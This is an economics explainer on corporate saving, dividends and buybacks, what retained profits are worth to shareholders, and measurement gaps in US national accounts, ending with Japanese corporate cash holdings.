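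Subtracting employees' shares from net payout is fair, even though employees normally pay little or nothing for them. Suppose the example firm pays 5 of its 60 in wages with new shares and spends 5 on buybacks. It has as much money for investment as if it had paid all its wages in cash and bought back nothing. But if statisticians do not record the shares as wages, the firm's saving is already 5 too high, and offsetting the buyback against the new shares would leave that error in adjusted saving.

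Defenders of buybacks also say that shareholders pass the money on to companies that need it more. The Roosevelt Institute's *Corporate Stocks* (2018) disputes this on the grounds that non-financial corporations had bought back more shares than they issued in most years since 2002. Fried and Wang's figures are compatible with that, since a net payout of 41 percent still means money left the listed companies on balance. But shareholders may also have lent the money to other companies by buying their bonds, which figures on share issues do not cover.

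Companies can also borrow to pay shareholders instead of using money they would otherwise invest. *Financing Payouts*, a study of how companies fund dividends and buybacks, attributes 30 percent of total payouts to net borrowing. New shares funded less than 3 percent, excluding those issued when employees exercised options. A company that borrows 5 to buy back shares can invest as much this year as it could before, and its saving and net lending do not change. The added debt, however, may make its next project harder to fund.

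Fried and Wang report that investment grew substantially in 2007–2016 and that cash balances also grew, so it is unlikely that companies in general were short of money. These totals do not show how much companies would have invested if they had paid out less. A comparison between companies is more useful for estimating that.

Kahle and Stulz found that listed firms spent less on buildings and equipment after 2000 than before, but that the decline was similar at firms that paid shareholders and firms that did not. If payouts had been the main cause, spending should have fallen more at the firms that made them. The comparison is imperfect because firms that pay nothing are often younger or less profitable and may have cut spending for lack of money. Still, the result is consistent with Gruber and Kamin, who found that the countries with the largest increases in payouts were not those where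 investment was most disappointing.

Older firms may have had less to spend their money on. *New research explains why corporate payouts are so high* (Eller College of Management, 2021) reports that young and small firms greatly increased their spending on intangible assets in the 2000s, while older firms raised theirs much less because they had already built most of what they needed. But Kahle and Stulz found that firms also paid out more of their free cash flow than before, so greater age, size and cash flow do not explain the whole change.

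In *Does Share Repurchase Legalization Really Harm Corporate Investments?*, Tobin and Wang studied countries that legalised buybacks and concluded that buybacks increase corporate investment. The increases were at least twice as large in countries where firms had more trouble raising capital or held more cash. One possible reason is that investors are more willing to fund a company if it can later return money it no longer needs. But governments that legalise buybacks may be making other financial-market reforms at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of buybacks.

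### Takeovers paid for in cash

Shareholders can also receive money when one company takes over another. Suppose the example firm cuts its dividend to 5 and spends the other 5 on buying a small rival from the families who own it. Its saving is 25 and its net lending 7, as with the buyback. Its adjusted saving is also 25, because it has repurchased none of its own shares, even though households still received 10 from the corporate sector.

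The takeover is an investment for the buyer, but for the corporate sector as a whole it is closer to a buyback, because the rival's machines already existed and the only change is that households have exchanged shares for cash. A complete measure of corporate payouts would therefore include cash takeovers, but only when the sellers are outside the corporate sector. If the rival belonged to another domestic company, the 5 would stay within the sector. If the buyer borrowed the 5 and left its dividend at 10, its saving and net lending would not change, but the families would still receive the money.

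Takeovers paid for in shares cause the opposite problem. If the example firm pays the families with new shares worth 5, no cash changes hands, but a measure of net payout that subtracts new shares would count them as 5 put into companies by investors. That is right if the rival was not already among the companies measured, since the group has gained a business. If it was, the disappearance of its shares should count as a payout of 5, which cancels out the new shares. Otherwise a wave of mergers among listed companies would make net payouts look too low.

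The families who sold for cash receive money once and give up their claim on the rival's later profits. Those profits now belong to the example firm, whose directors decide how much to pay out.

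## Whether kept profits make shareholders richer

A shareholder who receives no dividend and sells no shares gains from a company's profit only if her shares rise in value. A dollar of profit that the directors keep might add more than a dollar to the company's value, or much less, depending on how they use it.

### What a kept dollar is worth

In the standard theory, a share is worth all the payouts its holder can expect, with later payouts counting for less:

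> Value of a share = payout in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + payout in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + …

Here r is the required return, the return investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Payouts include dividends, buybacks, the price a bidder pays in a takeover, and whatever is left for shareholders if the company closes.

Suppose the required return is 10 percent, and a company invests one dollar of profit in a project that lasts indefinitely. The company pays out everything the project earns. The dollar raises the company's value by the project's annual return divided by the required return.

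| Return on the kept dollar | Extra payout each year | Added to the value of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | $0.12 | $1.20 |
| 10% | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 5% | $0.05 | $0.50 |

Payouts can come late without any loss to the owners, as long as the money eventually reaches them. A dollar that earns 10 percent a year grows to $17.45 in thirty years, which is worth $1 today when discounted at the same rate. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that the owners lose their claim, for instance because managers divert the money, the same dollar is worth only about 55 cents.

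The example firm's shares are worth 200 in total. The firm makes a net profit of 16, pays out 10 and keeps 6. If it paid out all 16 every year and stayed the same size, investors who require a 10 percent return would value it at 16 ÷ 0.10 = 160. Investors who pay 200 must therefore expect the firm to earn more than 10 percent on the profit it keeps.

Shares whose dividend grows steadily are worth next year's dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate. If a firm earns 16 next year, pays out 10 and keeps 6, and investors require 10 percent and expect growth of 5 percent, its shares are worth 10 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = 200. That growth requires profit to rise from 16 to 16.8 the following year, so the 6 must earn 0.8, a return of 13.3 percent. If investors decided that the firm would earn only 5 percent on the profit it keeps, the shares would drop to about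 123. The owners would then be better off if the firm paid out all its profit, which would make the shares worth 16 ÷ 0.10 = 160.

Because of taxes, shares can rise by less than a dollar for each dollar a firm keeps, even when the firm uses it well. If shareholders pay 15 percent tax on every payout, a dollar paid now leaves them with 85 cents. If the firm instead keeps the dollar and invests it at 10 percent, the later payouts are also worth 85 cents to them after tax. The shares therefore gain only 85 cents in value, but shareholders are no worse off than if the firm had paid the dollar out now.

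### Companies that pay nothing

Berkshire Hathaway, the American conglomerate that Warren Buffett ran from 1965 to 2025, paid its only dividend under him in 1967, yet it became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Buffett reinvested the profits at high returns, and shareholders kept their right to a later payout. He judged the policy by whether each dollar the company retained created at least a dollar of market value over time. From 2018, Berkshire returned some of the money to shareholders by buying back tens of billions of dollars of its shares.

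A share in a company that is certain never to pay its shareholders should be worth nothing to an outside holder, however much the company owns. Suppose the company's charter permanently rules out dividends, buybacks, a takeover and liquidation, and everyone believes it. Every payout in the formula is then zero. If the company reinvests everything at 10 percent a year, 100 of assets will grow to 1,745 after thirty years, but no shareholder will receive any of it.

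An investor might still buy the share in the hope of selling it to someone else. Economists call the part of a price that depends only on resale a bubble. The share is worth holding only if the bubble grows as fast as the return investors require. If a bubble starts at 0.1 percent of GDP and grows by 10 percent a year while the economy grows by 5 percent, it will be larger than GDP within 150 years. Investors who foresee that buyers must eventually run out have no reason to buy at the start. But in theory a bubble can last if the economy grows at least as fast as the required return, and in practice people buy overpriced shares because they expect to sell before the price falls.

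Control can also give value to shares that pay nothing. Someone who controls a company can draw a salary from it or steer contracts to her other businesses. Shareholders with enough votes may be able to change the payout policy, in which case it was never certain that the shares would pay nothing. If the example firm's shares fell to 50 because investors expected no payouts, a bidder could buy most of them, sell the plant and keep the proceeds. The prospect of such a bid supports the share price only if shareholders can replace the directors. An AI-run firm whose shareholders could not do so would lack that support.

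### Market value and the cost of capital

Tobin's q extends the test to a whole economy. If companies own plant that would cost 100 to replace and investors value the companies at 80, q is 0.8. On average, investors value the capital these companies have accumulated at less than it would cost to replace.

In most rich countries q rose from low levels in the 1970s, and by the 2000s it was around 1 or higher in Britain and the United States. In Germany it stayed well below 1, although German companies were successful exporters. One possible reason is that employees elect up to half of the supervisory board at large German companies, which may help them secure higher pay or safer jobs. If so, investors value German firms below the cost of their assets because some of the return goes to workers.

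A low q therefore does not prove that firms have wasted their profits. Market value measures what a company is worth to its investors. The cost of its assets may be closer to what the company is worth to everyone with a stake in it, including its workers. Some of the output that does not go to shareholders may still reach households as pay.

A high q is also hard to interpret, because either weak competition or uncounted assets can raise it. If statisticians count plant worth 100 but overlook software worth 20, and investors value the company at 120, measured q is 1.2 when it should be 1.

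### What investors pay for a dollar of cash

The replacement cost of cash doesn't have to be estimated, because it is the cash's face value. In *Corporate Financial Policy and the Value of Cash*, Faulkender and Wang (2006) estimated how much investors pay for a company's cash by comparing companies' share returns with changes in their cash. Suppose two similar companies are each worth 200, and one adds 10 more cash during the year than the other. If its shares return 4.7 percentage points more, its value has risen by an extra 9.4, so investors appear to value each extra dollar at 94 cents.

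That was the average in their sample. *The Marginal Value of Cash* (Dasgupta, Li and Li, 2022) reports that the value of an extra dollar of cash ranged from 45 cents to $1.15 across different groups of firms. Faulkender and Wang found that an extra dollar was worth less at companies that already had a lot of cash, had more debt or could raise money easily.

A dollar of cash can be worth more than a dollar because it saves a company the cost of raising money. *Existing Methods Provide Unreliable Estimates of the Marginal Value of Cash* (Halford, McConnell and colleagues, 2020) puts the average cost of selling new shares at 6 to 8 percent of the proceeds. At 8 percent, a company has to raise about $1.09 (1 ÷ 0.92) to have a dollar to spend. Halford and colleagues therefore expect a dollar of cash to be worth between $1 and about $1.09 at an average listed American company that raises outside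 funds.

Cash seems to be worth much less in firms where shareholders have little power. In *Corporate governance and the value of cash holdings*, Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2007) estimated that investors valued a dollar of cash in a poorly governed firm at only 42 to 88 cents, and that good governance roughly doubled this value.

The same pattern appears across countries. Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson (2006), in *Does the Contribution of Corporate Cash Holdings and Dividends to Firm Value Depend on Governance?*, found a much weaker link between cash and company value where the law protected investors poorly. An earlier working paper, *Do Firms in Countries with Poor Protection of Investor Rights Hold More Cash?*, estimated that a dollar of company cash was worth less than 65 cents to minority shareholders in such countries and about $1 where protection was good.

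Another possible reason for large cash balances, also considered in the working paper, is that companies in corrupt countries may need cash to pay officials. But if those payments make a company more profitable, the cash should be worth at least its face value to shareholders. The lower values fit better with the idea that controlling shareholders take some of the money.

Evidence on dividends also supports this explanation, because a controlling shareholder cannot divert money the company has already paid out to everyone. Pinkowitz and colleagues found that dividends mattered less for company value where investor protection was strong. In *International Evidence on Cash Holdings and Expected Managerial Agency Problems*, Kalcheva and Lins studied more than 5,000 firms in 31 countries. Where shareholder protection was weak, firms were worth less when controlling managers held more cash, and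 worth more when those managers paid dividends.

The exact values are much less certain than the pattern. Halford and colleagues applied Faulkender and Wang's method separately to years in which cash rose and years in which it fell. An extra dollar appeared to be worth $1.07 to shareholders, but losing a dollar appeared to cost them only 15 cents, when the two figures should be roughly equal. Even among firms that built up cash one year and spent it the next, the estimate changed by a factor of seven.

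A likely reason is that changes in cash coincide with other news. A company that wins a large customer may have more cash at the end of the year and better prospects, and its shares rise for both reasons. Dasgupta and colleagues trace the problem to an identity:

> Cash flow + net outside funding = change in other assets + change in cash + dividends

The usual method holds everything in the identity fixed except cash flow and the change in cash. An extra dollar of cash must then have come from an extra dollar of cash flow, which investors may expect to continue. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore argue that the method measures the value of a dollar of cash flow, not of a dollar the company already holds.

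Their alternative is a mathematical model of a manager who can invest money, keep it, pay it out or divert some of it. In the model, a dollar of cash at the average American firm is worth about $1.005 to shareholders after the loss from managers' private benefits. This estimate is weaker evidence than its precision suggests, because the model uses the same parameters for financing costs and managers' incentives at every firm. The model also assumes that managers pay money out once keeping it no longer benefits them, which keeps the value close to a dollar. The estimate therefore cannot rule out heavy losses at firms with unusually weak oversight.

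Windfalls offer a cleaner test. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer studied eleven firms with a q well below 1 that received unexpected money from lawsuits. As Dasgupta and colleagues recount, managers generally spent it in ways that suggested self-interest, and in the median case shareholders gained only 30 percent of the windfall. Eleven firms with poor prospects are not representative of companies in general, but they show how little a kept dollar can add for shareholders when managers have few good projects.

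Cash held by an average American company is probably worth close to its face value to shareholders, and less at firms they cannot control. This is weak evidence of what profit is worth to them once the company has spent it on a factory or data centre, because directors can still pay out cash but not money already spent.

### Why American shares became more valuable

The stock market can rise even when companies reinvest their profits badly. If the example firm cuts its annual wage bill by 5 and pays the money out to shareholders every year, its shares become worth 5 ÷ 0.10 = 50 more, although it has kept no extra profit. If it instead keeps the 5 each year and invests it at 5 percent, the shares rise by only 25. Shareholders are richer than before the wage cut in both cases, although in the second the reinvested money is worth only half what it would have been if paid out.

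This kind of shift from workers to shareholders may explain much of the American stock market's growth. Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson (2025), in *How the Wealth Was Won*, studied the years 1989 to 2017, when the value of American corporate equity per person grew by 7.2 percent a year after inflation. It multiplied more than sevenfold in that time. They attribute the increase to four causes:

| Cause | Share of the increase |
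|---|---|
| A larger part of output going to shareholders, mainly at workers' expense | 40% |
| Economic growth | 25% |
| Investors demanding less extra return for taking risks | 21% |
| Lower interest rates | 14% |

The last two causes raise the price of payouts without making them larger. If the required return falls from 10 to 8 percent, the value of a constant annual dividend of 10 rises from 100 to 125. An owner who sells can spend the gain, but the company has no more output to distribute than before.

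These shares depend on a model, because nobody can directly observe the profits investors expected or the return they required. The estimate has also changed since a draft of the same study, in which Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson (2019) attributed 54 percent of the increase in equity wealth to the shift towards shareholders. In both versions, the shift was the largest cause, and economic growth accounted for only about a quarter of the increase.

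The table does not list reinvested profit separately. Reinvestment could have contributed to economic growth, and shareholders could have gained from the shift in income whether companies paid out the extra profit or reinvested it sensibly. The boom is therefore good evidence that owners became richer, but not that they did so because companies kept more profit.

### Whether households act on the gain

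If shareholders know that companies are saving for them, they can save less themselves. Econlib (2005) compared corporations with banks, arguing that consumers ultimately own both the companies and their bank accounts, so when corporations save a lot, individuals are in effect saving a lot too. Economists say households "pierce the corporate veil" when they reason this way.

Suppose companies cut their dividends by 10 and keep the money, and the value of their shares rises by 10. The table compares three ways households might respond. In the bottom row, they ignore the rise in share value and spend nine tenths of any income they receive.

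| | Household income | Consumption | Household saving | Household and corporate saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veil | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Partial veil, Poterba's estimate | −10 | −2.5 to −5 | −5 to −7.5 | +2.5 to +5 |
| Complete veil | −10 | −9 | −1 | +9 |

The middle row uses Poterba's 1987 estimate for the United States, which the IMF quotes in *Awash with Cash*. He found that households reduce their own saving by 50 to 75 cents for each extra dollar companies save. Martin Feldstein had also found in the 1970s that households offset only part of companies' saving.

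If Poterba's estimate held worldwide, it would explain about half of the fall in household saving since 1980. Corporate saving rose by nearly 5 percentage points of world GDP, so households would be expected to cut their saving by about 2.5 to 3.7 points, compared with the nearly 6 points they actually cut. This calculation is rough, because American households in the 1980s may not have behaved like households elsewhere or later.

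The IMF considers the fall in total private saving (household plus corporate) in the G7 countries consistent with a partial veil, meaning that households offset only part of what companies save. This is hard to follow, because higher corporate saving should then raise the total. Something else must have reduced household saving.

Households that fully account for the profits companies keep may still not reduce their own saving by the full amount. If investors think managers will waste some of the money, shares might rise by only $7 for every $10 companies keep. Attentive shareholders would then consume less because they are poorer than if the profits had been paid out. Poterba's estimate cannot separate this response from inattention. The IMF also notes that some shareholders cannot easily borrow against their gains, and that others expect share prices to fall back.

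Auerbach and Hassett (1991) found less evidence of a veil. According to the IMF, they showed that consumption did not react to predictable changes in dividends, which is what one would expect if households had already taken the money into account. But they also found that moving money from companies to individuals would increase total consumption, even with total wealth unchanged, because people differ in how much they spend.

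Household records show how shareholders respond to gains more directly than national totals do. Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi used data on Swedish households' shareholdings and found that the less wealthy half spent about 23 percent of an unrealised gain on their shares, while the wealthiest 30 percent spent about 3 percent. Both groups spent a larger part of their dividends.

The 3 percent figure could reflect patience, because a household spreading a gain over thirty years would spend about that much each year. The different response to dividends is better evidence of a veil. Since a dividend leaves the owner no richer, a fully attentive owner would have little reason to spend it faster than a capital gain. If households in other countries behave like Sweden's, paying profits out raises consumption more than keeping them does, even when the shares rise by the full amount kept.

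### Who owns the shares

Shares made up a record 33 percent of the American household sector's wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

Most shares belong to a small part of the population. The wealthiest 1% of households held $28.3 trillion in corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the third quarter of 2025 (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*, 2026). The next 9% held another $20.9 trillion (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th Wealth Percentiles*, 2026). The top 0.1% alone held $13.3 trillion, nearly half of the top 1%'s total (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026).

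The top tenth's holdings grew by about $7.1 trillion in the first three quarters of 2025. American corporations had undistributed profits of about $0.9 trillion over the same period. Even if every dollar of those profits had added a dollar to the value of the top tenth's shares, they would have explained only about an eighth of the increase. The rest came mainly from higher prices for existing shares, although some households also bought more shares, and mutual funds also own foreign companies.

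The bottom half of households held 1.1 percent of all household-owned corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026). If retained profits raise the total value of households' shares by a dollar, this half therefore gains about one cent. These figures exclude shares held through workplace pension plans, so families with such plans gain somewhat more.

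## Errors and gaps in the statistics

Corporate saving is what remains after statisticians subtract several much larger amounts from value added, so a small error in one of those amounts can cause a proportionally large error in saving. The example firm from the first section pays wages of 60 and saves 20. If statisticians record the wages as 61 and find profit by subtraction, they will put gross saving at 19, which is 5 percent too low, and net saving at 5 instead of 6, which is 17 percent too low.

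Federal Reserve accounts from December 2024 show that American non-financial companies paid their employees $8,019 billion in 2023 and had net saving of $820 billion. If a 1 percent error in measured pay were offset in profits, measured net saving would change by about 10 percent. Net saving also depends on depreciation, which statisticians estimated at $2,162 billion. If that estimate was 5 percent too low, their figure for net saving was 16 percent too high.

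American statisticians avoid some of this by taking profits largely from tax returns, but they have to undo the effects of tax rules. In 2025 these companies' profits before tax fell by $136 billion while their gross saving rose by $233 billion, according to the Federal Reserve. The largest reason for the difference is that the depreciation they claimed rose by $410 billion, which lowered their reported profit but not their gross saving.

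### Two measures of net lending

Statisticians can calculate net lending in two ways. In the capital account they subtract investment from saving, which for the example firm gives 20 − 18 = 2. In the financial account they subtract new liabilities from newly acquired financial assets. If the firm used its 2 to repay a loan, its liabilities fell by 2, and net lending is again 2.

For a whole sector the answers never match. The Federal Reserve's June 2026 release contains three figures for American non-financial companies in 2025.

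| Net lending in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Saving minus investment, with the national discrepancy added | +263 |
| Saving minus investment | +33 |
| Financial assets acquired minus liabilities incurred | −99 |

The top figure is the version of FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Net Lending (+) or Borrowing (-) (Capital Account)* labelled as excluding the statistical discrepancy. The middle figure, also from FRED, is labelled as including it. The bottom figure is from the Federal Reserve's own table.

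The $230 billion difference between the top two rows seems to come from a problem with GDP rather than with companies. BEA measures output both by adding up spending and by adding up incomes. The totals should be equal, but spending was $326 billion higher in 2023 and $296 billion higher in 2024, according to DBnomics' *Less: Statistical discrepancy*. In each year from 2021 to 2024, the gap between the two versions of corporate net lending matches this discrepancy almost exactly. Using the +263 figure, unlike the +33, therefore means assuming that all the missing income was profit kept by non-financial companies. Some of it may have been wages or bank profits, or BEA may have overestimated spending.

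That leaves a gap of $132 billion between the capital and financial accounts, which the Federal Reserve calls the sector's statistical discrepancy. The notes to the Federal Reserve's *Integrated Macroeconomic Accounts for the United States* attribute it to differences in source data, timing and the treatment of financial subsidiaries. Suppose a carmaker has a division that lends to car buyers. The carmaker files one tax return for the whole group, so the division's profit counts toward the saving of non-financial companies. The financial account uses surveys and regulatory reports instead, and places the division's loans and debts in the financial sector.

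Three months later, the Federal Reserve had revised the financial-account figure for 2025 to −$45 billion in the September release (FRED, *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Net Lending (+) or Borrowing (-) (Financial Account) (IMA)*), and the discrepancy had shrunk to $78 billion in FRED's updated series. Comparing +$263 billion with −$45 billion therefore mixes different releases as well as different definitions.

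Whether American companies appear as net lenders or net borrowers can depend on which account is used. Saving minus investment and the financial account both show them as net lenders in 2009 and 2010. From 2011 to 2016, FRED's quarterly figures for the financial account add up to net borrowing of about $1.3 trillion. Adding the discrepancies for those six years in FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Statistical Discrepancy (IMA), Transactions*, which total $2.3 trillion, gives saving minus investment, which shows the same companies as net lenders of about $1.0 trillion. The American part of the corporate surplus therefore appeared in only one of the two accounts for most of the period in which economists were trying to explain that surplus.

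Neither account is clearly more accurate. The financial account has weaker detail. In 2022, "unidentified miscellaneous assets" made up $2.2 trillion of the $2.7 trillion of financial assets that companies acquired, according to the Federal Reserve. It also fluctuates widely, showing companies borrowing at an annual rate of $346 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and lending at a rate of $931 billion in the fourth. The capital account is steadier, but it could contain the same error every year.

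One also cannot check companies' figures against those of the sectors they deal with. In January 2026 the Federal Reserve put the household sector's discrepancy for 2024 at about $1 trillion, far more than any plausible figure for corporate net lending.

In 1982 the economist James Tobin complained that "disturbingly large, unexplained discrepancies" remained after an attempt to combine the American accounts. Teplin, Antoniewicz and colleagues (2006) quote him in *Integrated Macroeconomic Accounts for the United States*, which describes a joint effort by the Federal Reserve and BEA to find the causes. The agencies resolved some inconsistencies and left others for later.

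### The financing gap

The Federal Reserve publishes another measure, the financing gap, to show whether companies can pay for their capital spending with money they have at home:

> Financing gap = capital spending − (gross saving − foreign earnings retained abroad)

Gross saving here includes capital transfers, one-off payments such as investment grants. The gap has the opposite sign to net lending, so a positive gap means that companies have to find money elsewhere. The measure leaves out profits kept by foreign subsidiaries, because a company cannot use them to invest in the United States until the subsidiary sends them back.

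In 2024 the gap was $98 billion. Almost all of it came from this exclusion, because companies' total saving was only $5 billion less than their capital spending. In 2025 the subsidiaries sent home $23 billion more than they earned, and the Federal Reserve's calculation, in billions of dollars, became 3,076 − (3,184 + 23) = −131. This $131 billion surplus is larger than the $33 billion in the capital account, partly because of the foreign earnings and partly because the two tables use different figures for saving or investment.

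One unusual payment can distort these statistics, as it did in the first quarter of 2026. The gap dropped to −$635 billion at an annual rate, and saving including capital transfers rose by $617 billion. Almost all of the increase was a transfer to companies, probably tariff refunds, since the Federal Reserve has added a line to its accounts for refunds owed to companies. Companies received about $140 billion, which appears as $559 billion at an annual rate because the compilers multiply the quarterly figure by four. Without capital transfers, saving rose by only about $24 billion.

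### Profits kept in foreign subsidiaries

Statisticians credit a shareholder with its share of a foreign company's retained profit only if the shareholder is a direct investor, which normally means holding at least 10 percent of the votes. Suppose a foreign company retains a profit of 100 and a domestic firm owns 9 percent of it. The accounts add nothing to the firm's saving. If the firm owned another 2 percent, the accounts would add 11, although its claim on the profit would be only 2 larger.

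This treatment also explains why the large repatriation of foreign profits in 2018 barely shows up in American corporate saving. According to the Federal Reserve, dividends received by non-financial companies rose from $102 billion in 2017 to $947 billion in 2018. But reinvested foreign earnings fell from $327 billion to −$223 billion, offsetting about two thirds of that increase, because subsidiaries were paying out profits from earlier years that statisticians had already counted as their parents' saving. The companies also paid $358 billion more in dividends to their own shareholders, and their net saving rose by just $33 billion.

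### Profits booked in tax havens

A company can also move profit abroad on paper. Suppose the example firm transfers a patent to a subsidiary in Bermuda and pays it 10 a year for the right to use it. Leaving out taxes, the firm's American accounts change as follows:

| | Patent at home | Patent in Bermuda |
|---|---|---|
| Gross value added at home | 100 | 90 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Labour share | 60% | 67% |
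| Gross saving | 20 | 20 |
| Saving rate | 20% | 22% |

If an American firm that saves 20 pays its foreign subsidiary 10 to use a patent, the firm's measured value added falls by 10. Its saving stays at 20 because statisticians credit the subsidiary's profit back to the parent. Profit shifting therefore makes the American corporate saving rate, measured as a share of value added, too high. It also hides part of any fall in the labour share.

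In *Offshore Profit Shifting and Aggregate Measurement* (2022), Guvenen, Mataloni, Rassier and Ruhl try to correct for profit shifting. They divide each American multinational's worldwide profit among countries according to where it pays its staff and sells to outside customers. If a company makes a profit of 30 and has nine tenths of its payroll and sales in the United States, 27 of the profit counts as American, even if the company booked half of it in Bermuda. The method raises American value added and lowers the labour share. It cannot establish where a profit was truly earned, because a patent has no obvious location, and a formula based on pay will assign little profit to a country where a few engineers produced a valuable invention.

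Chen and colleagues argue that such reshuffling should cancel out in a world total. For the patent, it does cancel out if the data include Bermuda, because Bermuda's value added rises by the 10 that the United States loses. If Bermuda is missing, the world appears to have saving of 20 from value added of 90.

The omission of some tax havens from the data is too small an error to explain the rise in corporate saving. If the true saving rate had stayed at 15 percent, the measured rate would have reached 23 percent only if the missing havens held about 35 percent of corporate value added (15 ÷ 65 is 23 percent). But the countries in the data produced more than 85 percent of world GDP by 2007. If the missing havens held 2 percent of corporate value added, a true rate of 23 percent would appear as 23.5 percent.

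The opposite error occurs when a parent company moves to a tax haven. If the example firm becomes the subsidiary of a new parent in Bermuda, its net saving of 6 becomes Bermudan income and disappears from a dataset that excludes Bermuda. Moves like this would have hidden part of the rise in corporate saving. Profit shifting therefore does not strictly cancel out in these data. Neither error seems able to overturn the global trend, but figures for single countries are less reliable.

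In Ireland, the extreme case, GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinationals moved patents and other assets there. The Irish statistics office responded with modified gross national income, which excludes the retained profits of companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland and the depreciation on imported patents and leased aircraft. In recent years this measure has been between half and three fifths of GDP.

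A company with its headquarters in Dublin may have thousands of American shareholders, but if none owns 10 percent, the profit it retains counts as Irish saving. Statisticians also subtract depreciation before crediting profit to foreign parent companies. If a foreign-owned subsidiary in Cork holds a patent that loses 10 in value each year, that 10 stays in Ireland's gross corporate saving, even though Irish households have no claim on it. Chen and colleagues argue that the missing tax havens do not matter much, because corporate saving rose sharply in Ireland. Their data end before the 2015 surge, but some companies had already moved their headquarters to Ireland, so the Irish rise is weak evidence for their argument.

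### Inflation

Companies' reported profits can include gains that come only from rising prices. Suppose a copper dealer buys metal for 100, its price rises by 20 percent, and the dealer sells it for 130. The books show a profit of 30. But replacing the metal costs 120, so the dealer can spend or pay out only 10 without shrinking the business.

When prices rise, companies' reported profits can include gains on goods held in inventory, which national accountants remove with an inventory valuation adjustment. In 2021, when American inflation was picking up, the adjustment reduced non-financial companies' profits by $262 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's estimates at the time. Without it, their net saving of $632 billion would have looked about two fifths higher. The adjustment was small again by 2023 but grew to $169 billion at an annual rate in the first quarter of 2026, according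 to the Federal Reserve. This is one reason companies' unadjusted profits were then growing so much faster than their adjusted profits.

Old machines also make reported profits too high when prices rise. If a machine cost 100 and lasts ten years, its owner normally deducts 10 a year. If a new one now costs 150, the yearly wear on the machine is worth 15 at current prices, so reported profit is 5 too high. Statisticians correct for this too, but they do not correct interest payments for inflation, so the IMF had to make its own adjustment for the 1980s.

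### Research, software and data

Counting spending on research and software as investment raises measured saving, and the effect grows as that spending rises. At current prices, American non-financial companies' stock of software, research and other intellectual property rose by 71 percent between 2016 and 2023, while their stock of equipment rose by 39 percent.

The 2025 edition of the SNA extends this treatment to data, counting them as an asset if a firm produces them and uses them for more than a year. Statisticians value such data mainly by what it cost to collect and prepare them. The 2008 edition counted a database as an asset but left out the cost of obtaining the information in it.

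Suppose the example firm spends 4 a year on staff who record and organise data on how customers use its products. Under the new rules its value added rises to 104, its gross saving to 24 and its investment to 22. Its saving rate rises from 20 to 23 percent, and its net lending stays at 2. If the data lose 4 in value every year as they go out of date, depreciation also rises by 4 and net saving remains 6. Gross saving therefore exaggerates the change most for assets that have to be replaced quickly.

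For AI the new edition changes less. It classes AI systems as software, which already counted as investment, and recommends that countries show them separately. Counting training as investment can still make a loss-making company show positive saving. Suppose an AI company has revenue of 100 and costs of 130, including 50 to train a model that it will use for several years. If it treats training as a running cost, it reports a loss of 30. In the national accounts the 50 is investment, so the company has gross saving of 20 while it borrows 30 to stay open. A rise in the saving of AI companies could therefore mean that they were training more models rather than keeping income from anyone.

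Most countries plan to adopt the new edition around 2029 or 2030. They will probably revise earlier years at the same time, so comparing old and new releases could show a jump in corporate saving that never happened.

### Which businesses count as companies

American statisticians place partnerships outside the corporate sector, even large ones with full accounts that the international manual would treat like companies. They also assume that such businesses pay out all their income. According to the Federal Reserve, the net saving of the non-corporate sector is therefore zero.

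If the example firm were a partnership, the 6 it keeps would count as household income and saving, even if the partners had no right to withdraw it. An AI-run firm organised as a partnership could accumulate capital for decades, and American statistics would record all of it as saving by its human partners.

Companies can also move investment across the sector's boundary by having someone else own the buildings. Meta announced in October 2025 that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80 percent of the venture developing its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Meta kept 20 percent and agreed to lease the site. A company set up to own a single project, like this one, is called a special-purpose company.

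Suppose 10 of the example firm's investment of 18 is a data centre, and the firm instead leases it from a special-purpose company for 1 a year:

| | Owns the data centre | Leases it |
|---|---|---|
| Gross value added | 100 | 99 |
| Gross saving | 20 | 19 |
| Investment | 18 | 8 |
| Net lending | +2 | +11 |

The firm still uses the building, but it now looks like a company with nothing left to invest in. The 10 of borrowing is in the special-purpose company's accounts. If statisticians class that company as a non-financial corporation, the sector's investment total does not change. If it is legally a partnership, as many American property ventures are, the building and the debt are no longer counted in the corporate sector.

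## Japan: corporate cash and the pressure to pay it out

Japanese non-financial companies borrowed heavily until the 1990s but have been net lenders in almost every year since 1998. Their boards kept much of the profit, and the government and the stock exchange did not press them hard to use it until the 2010s.

The table gives totals from the annual survey of company accounts by Japan's Ministry of Finance. It covers companies outside finance and insurance in fiscal 2024, which ended in March 2025.

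| | Trillion yen | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Retained earnings | about 637 | Past profits not paid out, at the end of the year |
| Cash and deposits | about 300 | Money held at the end of the year |
| Ordinary profit | 114.7 | One year's profit before tax and one-off items |
| Investment | 55.5 | One year's spending on plant, equipment and software |

The record profit and investment figures come from the Ministry of Finance (財務省) summary, *年次別法人企業統計調査（令和６年度）* (2025). Retained earnings are about as large as Japan's yearly GDP, but companies hold less than half that amount in cash, and some of that cash was borrowed.

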